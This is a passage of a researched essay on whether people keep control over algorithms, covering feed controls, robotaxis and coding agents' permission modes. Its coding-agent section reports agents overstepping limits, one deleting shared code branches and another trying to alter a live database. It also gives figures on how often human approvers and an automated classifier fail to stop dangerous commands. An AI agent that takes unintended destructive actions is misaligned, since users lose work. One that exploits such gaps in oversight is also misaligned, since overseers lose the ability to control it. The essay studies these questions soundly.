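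Zara's franchisees were between employees and independent sellers. They could not choose another brand's clothes, but they could ignore Zara's software, and Zara responded by improving the screen. Employees can get similar treatment if they are hard to replace or if their employer values their judgment. Otherwise, the software company has to please its customer, the employer, who may want control over the staff as well as the algorithm. A vendor could satisfy such an employer with settings that limit how often staff override the software or filter out overrides likely to lose money.

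## Recommendation feeds with user controls

A recommendation feed is an algorithm that picks and orders posts or videos for each user, largely by predicting what will hold their attention. Instagram and YouTube users are freer than most staff who work with pricing software, because they chose the service and can leave whenever they like. But they usually pay nothing for it. Advertisers pay for their attention, so a control that leads users to scroll less costs the platform money, even if they are happier with the feed.

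### What users can change

Meta's Instagram launched a control called "Your Algorithm" in the US on 10 December 2025 and extended it to English-speaking users worldwide the following month. According to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025), it shows people a summary of their top interests and lets them type in topics for Reels, the app's short videos. They can add topics, remove them or ask to see less of them, but they can't ask for fewer ads, as Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* points out.

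In June 2026 Instagram brought the control to its main feed. Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users still could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, showed new ways to reach the control and said he wanted it to become central to the app. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that the most popular comments under Mosseri's post were all from users asking to see the people they follow. Instagram may be more willing to let people choose topics than accounts because choosing topics helps it recommend videos they will watch, whereas a feed of friends' posts soon runs out.

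Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, gives its users much more control. Since 2023 anyone has been able to write a feed algorithm and publish it for others to use. When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky gets a ranked list of posts from the feed creator's server and displays it. Most custom feeds collect posts that contain certain keywords. Few people write their own feed algorithm, so most users exercise control by choosing one that somebody else has written.

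The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some control by requiring very large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, which means using data about a person to predict what they will like. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that Facebook and Instagram had such an option but switched back to the profiled feed whenever users reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to remember users' choices.

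Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them for Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the order. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and maintains that it complies with the Act.

An option can also be legal but unattractive. EDRi, a European association of digital rights groups, complains that people who switch off profiling on YouTube get a blank screen and lose their watch history.

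### How many people use the controls

In surveys, many people say they want less profiling. In a 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling users by default, and only 9% were against this. But People v. Big Tech, a group that campaigns for this change, commissioned the poll, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with it.

Bluesky provides the best outside evidence of what people do, because much of its data is public. Users can privately pin a custom feed to their home screen or publicly "like" it. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, found that 139,000 of 5 million users, just under 3%, had liked at least one feed.

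The share seems to have stayed low. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, scanned 33.2 million accounts in January 2026 and gathered data on 88,302 custom feeds. The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total, so at most 4% of accounts had liked one. If people liked about two feeds each, as they did in 2024, the figure is closer to 2%.

Both percentages probably understate use, because some people pin or read a feed without liking it and many Bluesky accounts are dormant. Everything-PR, a trade site, cites an estimate of 10.4 million monthly mobile users in June 2026. If people who liked feeds averaged two likes each and were all still active, about 6% of those monthly users would have liked a feed. Bluesky users also have less need for a custom feed than Instagram users, because their default feed, according to the 2024 study, is a chronological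 list of posts from accounts they follow.

The custom feeds have very uneven audiences. Nearly half had no likes. Among the rest, the median was 3, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. For 79% of feeds, Zhou and colleagues found no active consumers, which they defined as people who had liked both the feed and at least one of its 500 latest posts.

But a small group can keep returning to a feed it has chosen. *Paper Skygest* is a custom feed that shows researchers posts about academic papers from accounts they follow. Its logs record visits, which are better evidence of use than likes. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports that the feed had an average of 1,029 different visitors a day and 1,614 a week up to September 2025, and that its audience was growing. These averages imply that the average visitor in a typical week came on four or five days.

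Much less is known about the large platforms. In August 2025 the European Commission sought outside experts to help it learn, among other things, how often people switch to a feed that doesn't use profiling. Fabbri ends his account of the Dutch case by asking whether people will use the control they have won.

Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in September 2026 that engagement can fall by half with a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Australia was then consulting on whether to make platforms offer the choice, so he had an interest in making it look unpopular. The result would also mean more if users had chosen the chronological feed themselves than if Instagram had imposed it on them for a test. But if engagement does fall by half, Meta has a strong financial reason to make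 the option hard to keep.

### A slider that shuffled the posts

Platforms could avoid this cost if users were just as happy with a control that did nothing useful. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this with an experimental Twitter feed in two linked studies, one with interviews and one online. *The illusion of control* (2018) reports that people were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

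The feed showed ten posts at a time, and the control was a slider labelled "Popularity". The experiment compared three conditions:

- a working slider, which selected posts by how popular they were
- a placebo slider, which selected posts at random
- no slider

People with the placebo slider rated their satisfaction about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale than people with no slider. People with either slider often blamed themselves when the posts did not match the setting they had chosen. In the forecasting experiments, people had hardly cared how much they could change, and the slider results suggested that they might not need to change anything.

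Later research gives much weaker support for the placebo effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, repeated the test with 762 US adults in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). Participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale.

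The design of the original feed may explain much of the difference. That feed showed only ten posts, so even Vaccaro's random placebo slider may have been useful, because moving it brought up new ones. In the later experiment, people could scroll for the full minute, so they did not need a slider to find more posts.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether people simply like having a control available. Only 28% of those with the placebo slider and 32% of those with the working one used it. The people who did were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control, but those who didn't were no more satisfied than people without a slider. In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users who browsed their own feeds, about two-thirds used the slider, but average satisfaction was about the same with or without it.

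*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a larger project with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants, casts doubt on the general idea behind placebo controls. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

The replication weakens the case for pleasing users with a fake control, but it doesn't strengthen the case for real ones either, because the working slider did no better than the placebo. Perhaps few people want to adjust popularity in particular. Nobody in these experiments could choose between feeds or leave for another service, so the results cannot show whether a working control attracts or keeps customers.

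### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube users can reject a recommendation with buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to test how well these buttons work. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes the study, the largest independent experiment on YouTube's controls.

The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. When they clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for each participant. Mozilla checked whether YouTube kept recommending similar videos. Research assistants rated the similarity of some pairs of videos, and trained software rated the rest. The most effective button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented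 only 11%.

TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports YouTube's reply that Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons, which are meant to block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. That is a fair point about the design, but many users evidently expect the buttons to do more. Someone who rejects a video about a gruesome medical case probably doesn't want another one from a different channel.

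Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got much better results with simulated users. In August 2022 they ran 140 automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics. They then had each account repeat a single action up to 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. They also asked 300 US adults about the buttons.

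| Action | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in homepage recommendations on the topic (Liu and colleagues) | People who knew of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

"Not interested" was the least effective button in Mozilla's study but the most effective in the simulation. This is probably partly because the automated accounts only rejected videos, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and may have watched videos like those they had rejected. The two studies also defined an unwanted video differently. The button's success in the simulation was limited to the homepage, and none of the actions significantly reduced unwanted recommendations on the page where people watch a video.

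So the buttons have some effect, but making them work can take more persistence than most people have. Many people don't know the buttons exist, but those who do often use them. Of the people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested", 83% said they had clicked it. This is far above the rates on Bluesky, though the two are hard to compare because one is a survey answer about ever having clicked a button and the other counts public likes. Still, it suggests that people will use a one-click control when something annoys them, even if they would never look for a new feed.

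### Whether users leave when control is weak

If users are content with controls that change little, a platform can advertise a new setting that gives only the appearance of control, and keep the engagement it would lose with a more powerful one. Social Media Today, a trade publication, wrote that Instagram's "Your Algorithm" might give people at least the illusion of influence. The control may well do more than that, but users cannot easily check, because they never see the feed they would have had without it.

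People may leave a service if they notice that its controls don't work. Mozilla found that people felt YouTube's buttons made no difference, and some had turned to privacy tools or changed how they watched videos. But the study covered only people who still used YouTube, so it doesn't show how many people had left.

Interviews give some direct evidence that users leave platforms. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 12 participants said they had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. Some did this to correct the algorithm. One man stayed away from an app for a while and found fewer unwanted recommendations when he returned. Temporary departures like his give a platform less reason to change than permanent ones. The participants were also reacting to poor recommendations, which a platform can fix with a better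 algorithm without giving users more control.

Bluesky, with its custom feeds, should gain if people leave other platforms in search of control. It had passed 45 million registered accounts by September 2026, but its monthly mobile users had fallen by more than half from a peak of about 22 million in late 2024. Custom feeds were evidently not enough to keep those users. But Bluesky also lacked features that its rivals had, such as private accounts and drafts, so the decline doesn't prove that people care little about control. Its head of product said the basics had to be solid before people would stay, according to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap*. For most users, control over the feed seems to matter less than these basics, and probably less than where their friends are.

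The people who create Bluesky's custom feeds, which give users their control, also earn little from them. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators and found that they were mostly unpaid hobbyists, who often paid for servers themselves and received little feedback from their readers. One said they didn't really understand the filter behind their feed and avoided changing it. If many users were willing to pay for a better algorithm they chose themselves, more of these creators should be earning a living from their feeds.

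Better information might make users more demanding. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people try three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed. The participants' experience depended less on how many controls they had than on whether they could check the results and correct mistakes. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the finding fits the complaints about YouTube. If a platform showed people what each setting had changed, they would be more likely to notice weak settings and object to them, which may be why so few platforms do this.

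The Dutch ruling makes it possible to measure demand more directly. When a Dutch user chooses a feed without profiling, Meta must now remember that choice, while in the rest of the EU it still lapses. Meta has the data to compare how many people keep such a feed in the Netherlands with how many do in Belgium or Germany. If many more keep it in the Netherlands, the design of the option explains much of the low use elsewhere. If hardly any Dutch users keep it, Meta would lose little by offering it everywhere.

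## Driverless taxis: riders who accept a car with no driver

A robotaxi is a taxi with no driver. Passengers order one through an app and choose where to go. They can ask the car to pull over, but they cannot steer it. A robotaxi's mistake can kill someone, unlike a bad recommendation on Instagram, so people who want a human in charge of anything should want one here. In surveys, most people say they want a human driver. Yet Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells several hundred thousand robotaxi rides a week, at higher average prices than rivals with human drivers.

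### Rides, cities and steering wheels

Waymo operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. By February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 rides a week, and InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, puts the weekly figure at nearly half a million. The best recent data come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier.

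Tesla runs a more limited service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a human safety driver in each car. According to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), Tesla cannot go fully driverless in California until it clears regulatory hurdles, which could take until 2027. Since Tesla has to keep its safety drivers for now, their presence is not evidence of what passengers want.

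Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel, but passengers may not use it. Tesla's new Cybercab has no wheel or pedals at all. Waymo has won its customers without offering them a way to take over, though Simmons may be right that even an awkward one would make self-driving cars easier to accept.

### What people say and who rides

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly surveys US drivers about self-driving cars. In 2025, six in ten said they would be afraid to ride in one and 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier, Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. About three-quarters knew of robotaxis, but 53% would not choose to ride in one.

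Other polls had similar results. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 US adults which taxi they would take if price and convenience were the same. Of these, 78% chose a human driver and 9% chose a driverless car. In a 2026 poll that Hawkins describes in *Most people still don’t want anything to do with robotaxis*, one in three respondents said no amount of money would get them into a robotaxi.

These answers are consistent with Waymo's growth, because a company can fill its cars with a small minority of the population. In February 2026, only 5% of 5,119 US adults said they had ever ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults at about the same time.

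Most people in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, have not tried a driverless taxi either. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of 1,280 residents had taken a driverless ride in the previous year, while 28% had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. So at most 18% of those who used human-driven services had also tried a driverless one. Price and limited coverage must explain some of this gap, but stated distrust may well be the reason for many residents.

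Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would feel comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of that gap must have existed before the first ride, since nervous people are less likely to take one. Riders also differ from other people in education, since 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3% of those with some college or an associate degree.

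Willingness also depends on who or what is in the car. In a 2026 survey by the market research firm J.D. Power, 54% of consumers had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but 31% trusted it to carry children. InsideEVs reports that about 30% of parents in areas Waymo serves would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% in cities it does not serve. Seeing the cars regularly may have reassured some parents, although Waymo also chose cities where it expected to find customers.

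Some passengers like the absence of a driver. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women rated driverless services as safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with drivers. But only 9% of all respondents considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. A woman travelling alone at night may reasonably worry more about harassment or crime than about a crash.

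People can also think less of a company while becoming more willing to use it. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while the share who would consider using it grew. A seller who looked only at impressions would have expected to lose customers.

### What passengers pay

Obi, a company that compares ride fares, found that Waymo charged substantially more than its rivals in 2025. Obi repeated the comparison between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026, using nearly 95,000 simulated ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* gives the average fares from both comparisons.

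| | April 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 13% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27% |

These are quoted prices, so they don't show how many people accepted them. But Waymo sold millions of rides in California while charging such fares, and its customers could have paid less for a human driver by opening another app. Waymo's passengers pay extra for a ride in which nobody in the car has control, whereas the participants in the study by Owens and colleagues gave up money to keep control.

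But they may be paying extra for the privacy, the vehicle or the novelty rather than for the absence of a driver. The premium is also smaller for riders who would have tipped a human driver. According to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*, Obi's 2025 survey found that 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft and that 42.7% of all respondents would pay a premium. The second figure is hard to reconcile with YouGov's 9% who would choose a driverless taxi at the same price. The two firms probably surveyed quite different people, and neither survey required respondents to pay for a ride.

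Receipts suggest that passengers accept driverless cars without giving up human drivers. YipitData, a market research firm, followed 268 people who had started using Waymo in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but trips also fell by 13.2% among 9,493 Uber customers who had never used Waymo. Over the same period, the Waymo users' total rides across all services rose by 11%. The sample is small and these were unusually heavy users, but they seem to take whichever car suits them at the time.

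Tesla's low fares are weak evidence of how much passengers value having a human in the car. Obi (2026) reports that Tesla charged an average of $1.99 per kilometre, less than half as much as Waymo, Uber or Lyft, even though it was also paying a safety driver. Axios thinks Tesla was probably subsidising the rides, and passengers had to wait longer for them.

Waymo's own fares may not cover its costs. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses, but investors are paying for much of Waymo's expansion. They expect it to make money eventually, largely because it doesn't have to pay drivers.

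So far, people who prefer a human driver have not had to pay extra for one, and in San Francisco they have paid less. Their preference will be tested if driverless rides become clearly cheaper. YouGov asked people to choose between rides at the same price, so its 78% figure doesn't measure how many would pay 20% more for a human driver.

Many riders might not even ask for a human driver. In *Booking.com of robotaxi*, Asplund counts more than 25 partnerships between Uber and self-driving companies. If Uber's app sent whichever car was nearest, passengers who wanted a human driver would have to refuse the driverless car and perhaps wait. Much would depend on the default, as with Zalando's prices.

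### After crashes and service failures

Robotaxi passengers rarely see a serious error. The 2015 experiments suggest that people would abandon robotaxis after seeing them err, but participants in those experiments watched the model miss repeatedly. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, or about one for every 20,000 rides. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, even when the car is empty. Waymo's remote staff had to help a car more often, about 4 times per 100 rides.

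Most people therefore learn about robotaxis' mistakes from the news. AAA's surveys give a rough idea of how people react. The figures below come from Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and Puma.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
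|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

Fear of driverless cars rose by 10 points around the time an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and AAA blamed the rise on high-profile accidents. But the larger rise, between 2022 and 2023, came before the best-known robotaxi accident, and fear was slightly lower in the first survey after that accident.

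That accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. By the end of the month, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits and the company had halted its driverless service nationwide. Cruise later shut down. Because the regulator and the company stopped the service so quickly, we don't know whether passengers would have kept riding.

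Waymo's passengers did have that choice, and its ridership grew several times over in the next two years. This growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because Waymo was also adding cars and cities and had lost a competitor. It also had a waiting list. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company took nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas from its interest list before opening to everyone there. When more people want rides than the cars can serve, new riders can replace any who quit out of fear, and the number of rides hardly changes.

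Ridership dropped more clearly in 2026, after a service failure. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and began to return to them at the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 315,000 a week in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip. If so, passengers may have objected only to slower journeys and come back once the service improved. The 2015 participants had no chance to see the model improve.

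The effect of future failures on demand may be easier to see in the California figures. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles there had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. One explanation Hubbard offers is that the fleet has grown faster than demand. With spare cars on the road, a loss of customers after a crash should directly reduce the number of rides.

Robotaxis fit the prediction of Dietvorst and colleagues that people will use an algorithm whose errors are very rare or unseen. For now, they are evidence against the broader idea that any widely reported mistake will drive customers away for good.

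### Passengers and drivers

Someone who takes a Waymo instead of an Uber gives up a human driver but no control over the driving, since a taxi passenger has none to begin with. Many customers evidently don't insist on having a human in charge, but robotaxis cannot show whether people would give up a decision they now make themselves. Private cars are the better test for that.

Americans' stated preferences about driverless cars have barely changed. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 73% of Americans told Gallup in October 2025 that they would rather own a car they drive themselves, compared with 75% in 2018. The share who would own or lease a driverless car was 19% in both years. Over the same period, the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, so people were not refusing because they thought the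 technology was unrealistic.

But many of them do think it is dangerous. The share who believed roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated cars rose from 47% to 58%. Drivers who think the machine drives worse than they do have a reason to keep driving even if they don't enjoy being in control, and better evidence on safety could remove that reason.

Batur and Pendyala offer a way to separate the two motives. Three in four of their respondents wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. People who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as those who had not to consider AI-powered transport more reliable, but they were just as likely to want manual control. This is some of the best evidence so far that people can think highly of a system and still want to be able to override it.

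Still, the riders in that survey had already ridden in a self-driving car, and anyone who took a Waymo could not take over the driving. They said they wanted a manual option, but its absence did not keep them out of the car. The question also described an emergency. A driver who wants a brake pedal in case the software fails might be content never to use it, and would then be in charge only in the sense Simmons had in mind.

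The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers' preferences shifted towards Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises and can take over at any moment. Over the same years, drivers became less comfortable with fully automated private cars and robotaxis but more comfortable with fully automated trains. Of the systems on the road, Level 2 is the closest to an adjustable algorithm. But the shift need not reflect a love of driving, because drivers also came to trust Level 2 more and consider it safer, and malfunction was their most common worry at every level of automation.

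None of these surveys measured the control premium, the extra amount buyers would pay for manual controls. Every car these drivers have owned came with a steering wheel, so they may say they want one out of habit, even if they wouldn't pay extra for it. To measure the premium, a carmaker would have to offer the same self-driving car with and without manual controls and see how many buyers paid for them.

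Drivers could also give up control to save money. If robotaxis become cheap enough, some households will sell a car, or not replace one, because rides cost less than parking, insurance and repairs. A person who told Gallup they preferred to drive might then become a passenger without having changed their mind.

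## Coding agents: from approving each action to automatic approval

Unlike a taxi passenger, a programmer who hands work to a coding agent gives up decisions they used to make. The AI is capable, its mistakes can destroy work, and users can usually change how many of its actions they approve with a keystroke or two. These conditions make coding agents the closest test so far of whether people keep control over capable AI when they are free to give that control up. Users also get plenty of practice. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week on it.

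### What a permission prompt is for

A coding agent is an AI agent that does software work. To fix a bug, for example, it reads and edits the project's files, runs commands on the user's computer, checks the results and continues until the job is done or it needs an answer. The commands are often the riskier part, since one may run the project's tests and the next may delete a folder. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an action such as reading a file of passwords can do harm that never shows in the finished code.

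A permission prompt is the agent's request for the user's approval before it takes a single action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can approve or refuse, and sometimes they can choose "don't ask again", which Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes.

Until August 2026, every new user started in this mode for safety reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists mistakes from the company's own log in which agents did things users had not intended. One agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to alter a live database. Anthropic does not seem to have added the approval prompts to win over hesitant customers, but they may have had that effect, as overrides did in the forecasting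 experiments.

### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the best record of how users' habits change with experience. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

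More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions of experience. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted around 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, experienced users still exercise control, but in a way that takes less effort. Their willingness to stop approving each action also resembles the 2018 finding that people who had been able to adjust a model became more willing to rely on it alone.

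This reading is plausible, but a higher interruption rate does not prove closer supervision. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. At least some of these users interrupted out of impatience rather than vigilance.

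Experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Beginners can also stop an agent by refusing an approval prompt, which may not count as an interruption, so total checking could have fallen even while interruptions rose.

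Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And because Manual mode was the default, some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people who never wanted Manual mode but took time to switch.

The most experienced users were also an unusual group. Someone had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 between September and February. People who disliked the agent, or who never came to trust it, would have stopped using it long before then. Even so, the most experienced users left full auto-approve off in more than half of their sessions.

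People may also interrupt agents less often as the agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### The change of default

By June 2026, many users had already cut down the approval prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Almost half of active terminal users had written rules that approved commands in advance, and nearly all of them had at least one rule broad enough to allow almost any command.

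These figures are better evidence about demand than the later ones because the product required approval by default. Users went to some trouble to avoid this, even though Anthropic described bypassing approval as unsafe in most situations.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, an option it introduced in March. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

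On 7 August 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default, and it did so in stages.

| When (2026) | Customers | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Individuals and teams on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | New Claude Code sessions start in auto mode |
| August to late September | Enterprise plan, direct access to the models (the API) and other companies' cloud platforms | Auto mode stays optional, so that administrators can review it |
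| 25 September | All plans | New sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode |
| Last week of October | Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto mode is due to become the default in most other Claude apps |

The September date comes from *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a beginner's guide in Chinese. Anthropic's documentation and *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) both tie the change to version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic said it would email Enterprise customers' administrators before auto mode became their organisations' default.

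Users can still return to Manual mode, and those who had set their own default kept it. But Vonk (2026), a developer who had chosen auto mode in June, points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Before August, users in automatic sessions had usually chosen that mode, but now they may simply have opened the program. The best measure of demand would be the share of users who switch back to Manual, which Anthropic did not include in its October update.

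The history fits the adoption route fairly well. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users were switching off manual approval, and within months manual approval went from the default to an option.

### What manual approval costs

Approval prompts take up users' time. Among business customers that had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. If auto mode caused the whole difference, someone who insisted on approving each action would give up about a fifth of the output they would have with auto mode. That is more than the control premium that Owens and colleagues estimated.

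Auto mode probably didn't cause all of the difference in pull requests. The most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it, and Anthropic does not describe any random assignment. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how large or useful they were. But approval prompts surely slow programmers down somewhat. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

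Automatic checking can also cost customers money, because the classifier uses computing power. Anthropic stopped charging for this on its individual and team plans a week before the change, so those customers did not have to weigh the cost against their own time. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user of OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, asked why automatic reviews made up so much of their usage and whether they could turn them off.

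### How carefully people had been checking

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In March it had reported 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. In documentation quoted by timwei, it expects this to happen "after the tenth approval".

The figure proves little on its own, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. It matters more whether people stop the dangerous ones, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

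The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The check caught 800 that testers had approved, and testers caught only 6 that the check had let through. Adding human approval to the check would therefore have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. The testers also became less likely to stop dangerous commands as a session went on, catching about 17% early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

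People would probably do better in real work than in this comparison. The testers knew they were in a study and had no project of their own to lose. A programmer may read a command more closely if it could delete a month of their work. But real work also brings deadlines and far more approval prompts, which tend to make people read less closely.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. It looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

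The automated check also makes mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. The company wrote then that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably be worse off switching to it. Its August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. So Anthropic's case for automatic approval is that most users do not review actions carefully.

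### The vendor's interest and the independent evidence

Anthropic has a commercial reason to like these findings, because it sells the use of its models. In its announcement, it says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. In February, it also advised policymakers against requiring a human to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive likewise say that AI can already do more than people ask of it.

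Independent studies broadly agree that people approve many actions without much thought, though the studies rely mostly on self-reports. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Users who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, even after the researchers accounted for how much each group used agents.

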